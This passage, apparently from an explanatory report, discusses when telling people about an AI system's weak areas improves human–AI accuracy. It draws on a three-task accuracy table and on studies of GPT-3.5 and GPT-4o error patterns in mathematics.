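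People's own ability also helps to explain where specific information raised accuracy.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People shown the AI's answers | With more specific information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic lights | 78.5% | 79.0% | 77.2% | 82.6% (lessons) |
| Incomes above $80,000 | 78.0% | 80.0% | 79.0% | 82.5% (confidence) |
| Exam questions | 52.8% | 72.9% | 75.0% | 74.4% (lessons) |

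In the first two tasks, people were about as accurate as the AI, so they had a fair chance of being right where it was wrong. On the exam questions, they were much less accurate. There is also little room for improvement when people are much more accurate than the AI. On Cabrera and colleagues' satellite images, people were so much better that they corrected the AI's errors without being warned. Three tasks are too few to establish a rule, and similar overall accuracy doesn't help if people and the AI get the same cases wrong.

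The number of weaknesses also matters, because people have to remember them. On school mathematics problems covering 49 skills, Stringham and colleagues found five weak skills worth teaching users about for GPT-3.5, which together covered 38% of its errors. For the more accurate GPT-4o, they found only one, covering 11%. One weakness is easier to remember than five, but knowing it would leave users unprepared for the other 89% of GPT-4o's errors.

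Cabrera and colleagues therefore recommend keeping descriptions short and limiting them to weaknesses that are common or have serious consequences. Software can reduce the burden further by showing a figure only when a case belongs to a weak group, as theirs did. This works only if the software's data include the feature that defines the group. If only the doctor knows about that feature, such as a past operation, the doctor still has to remember the warning.
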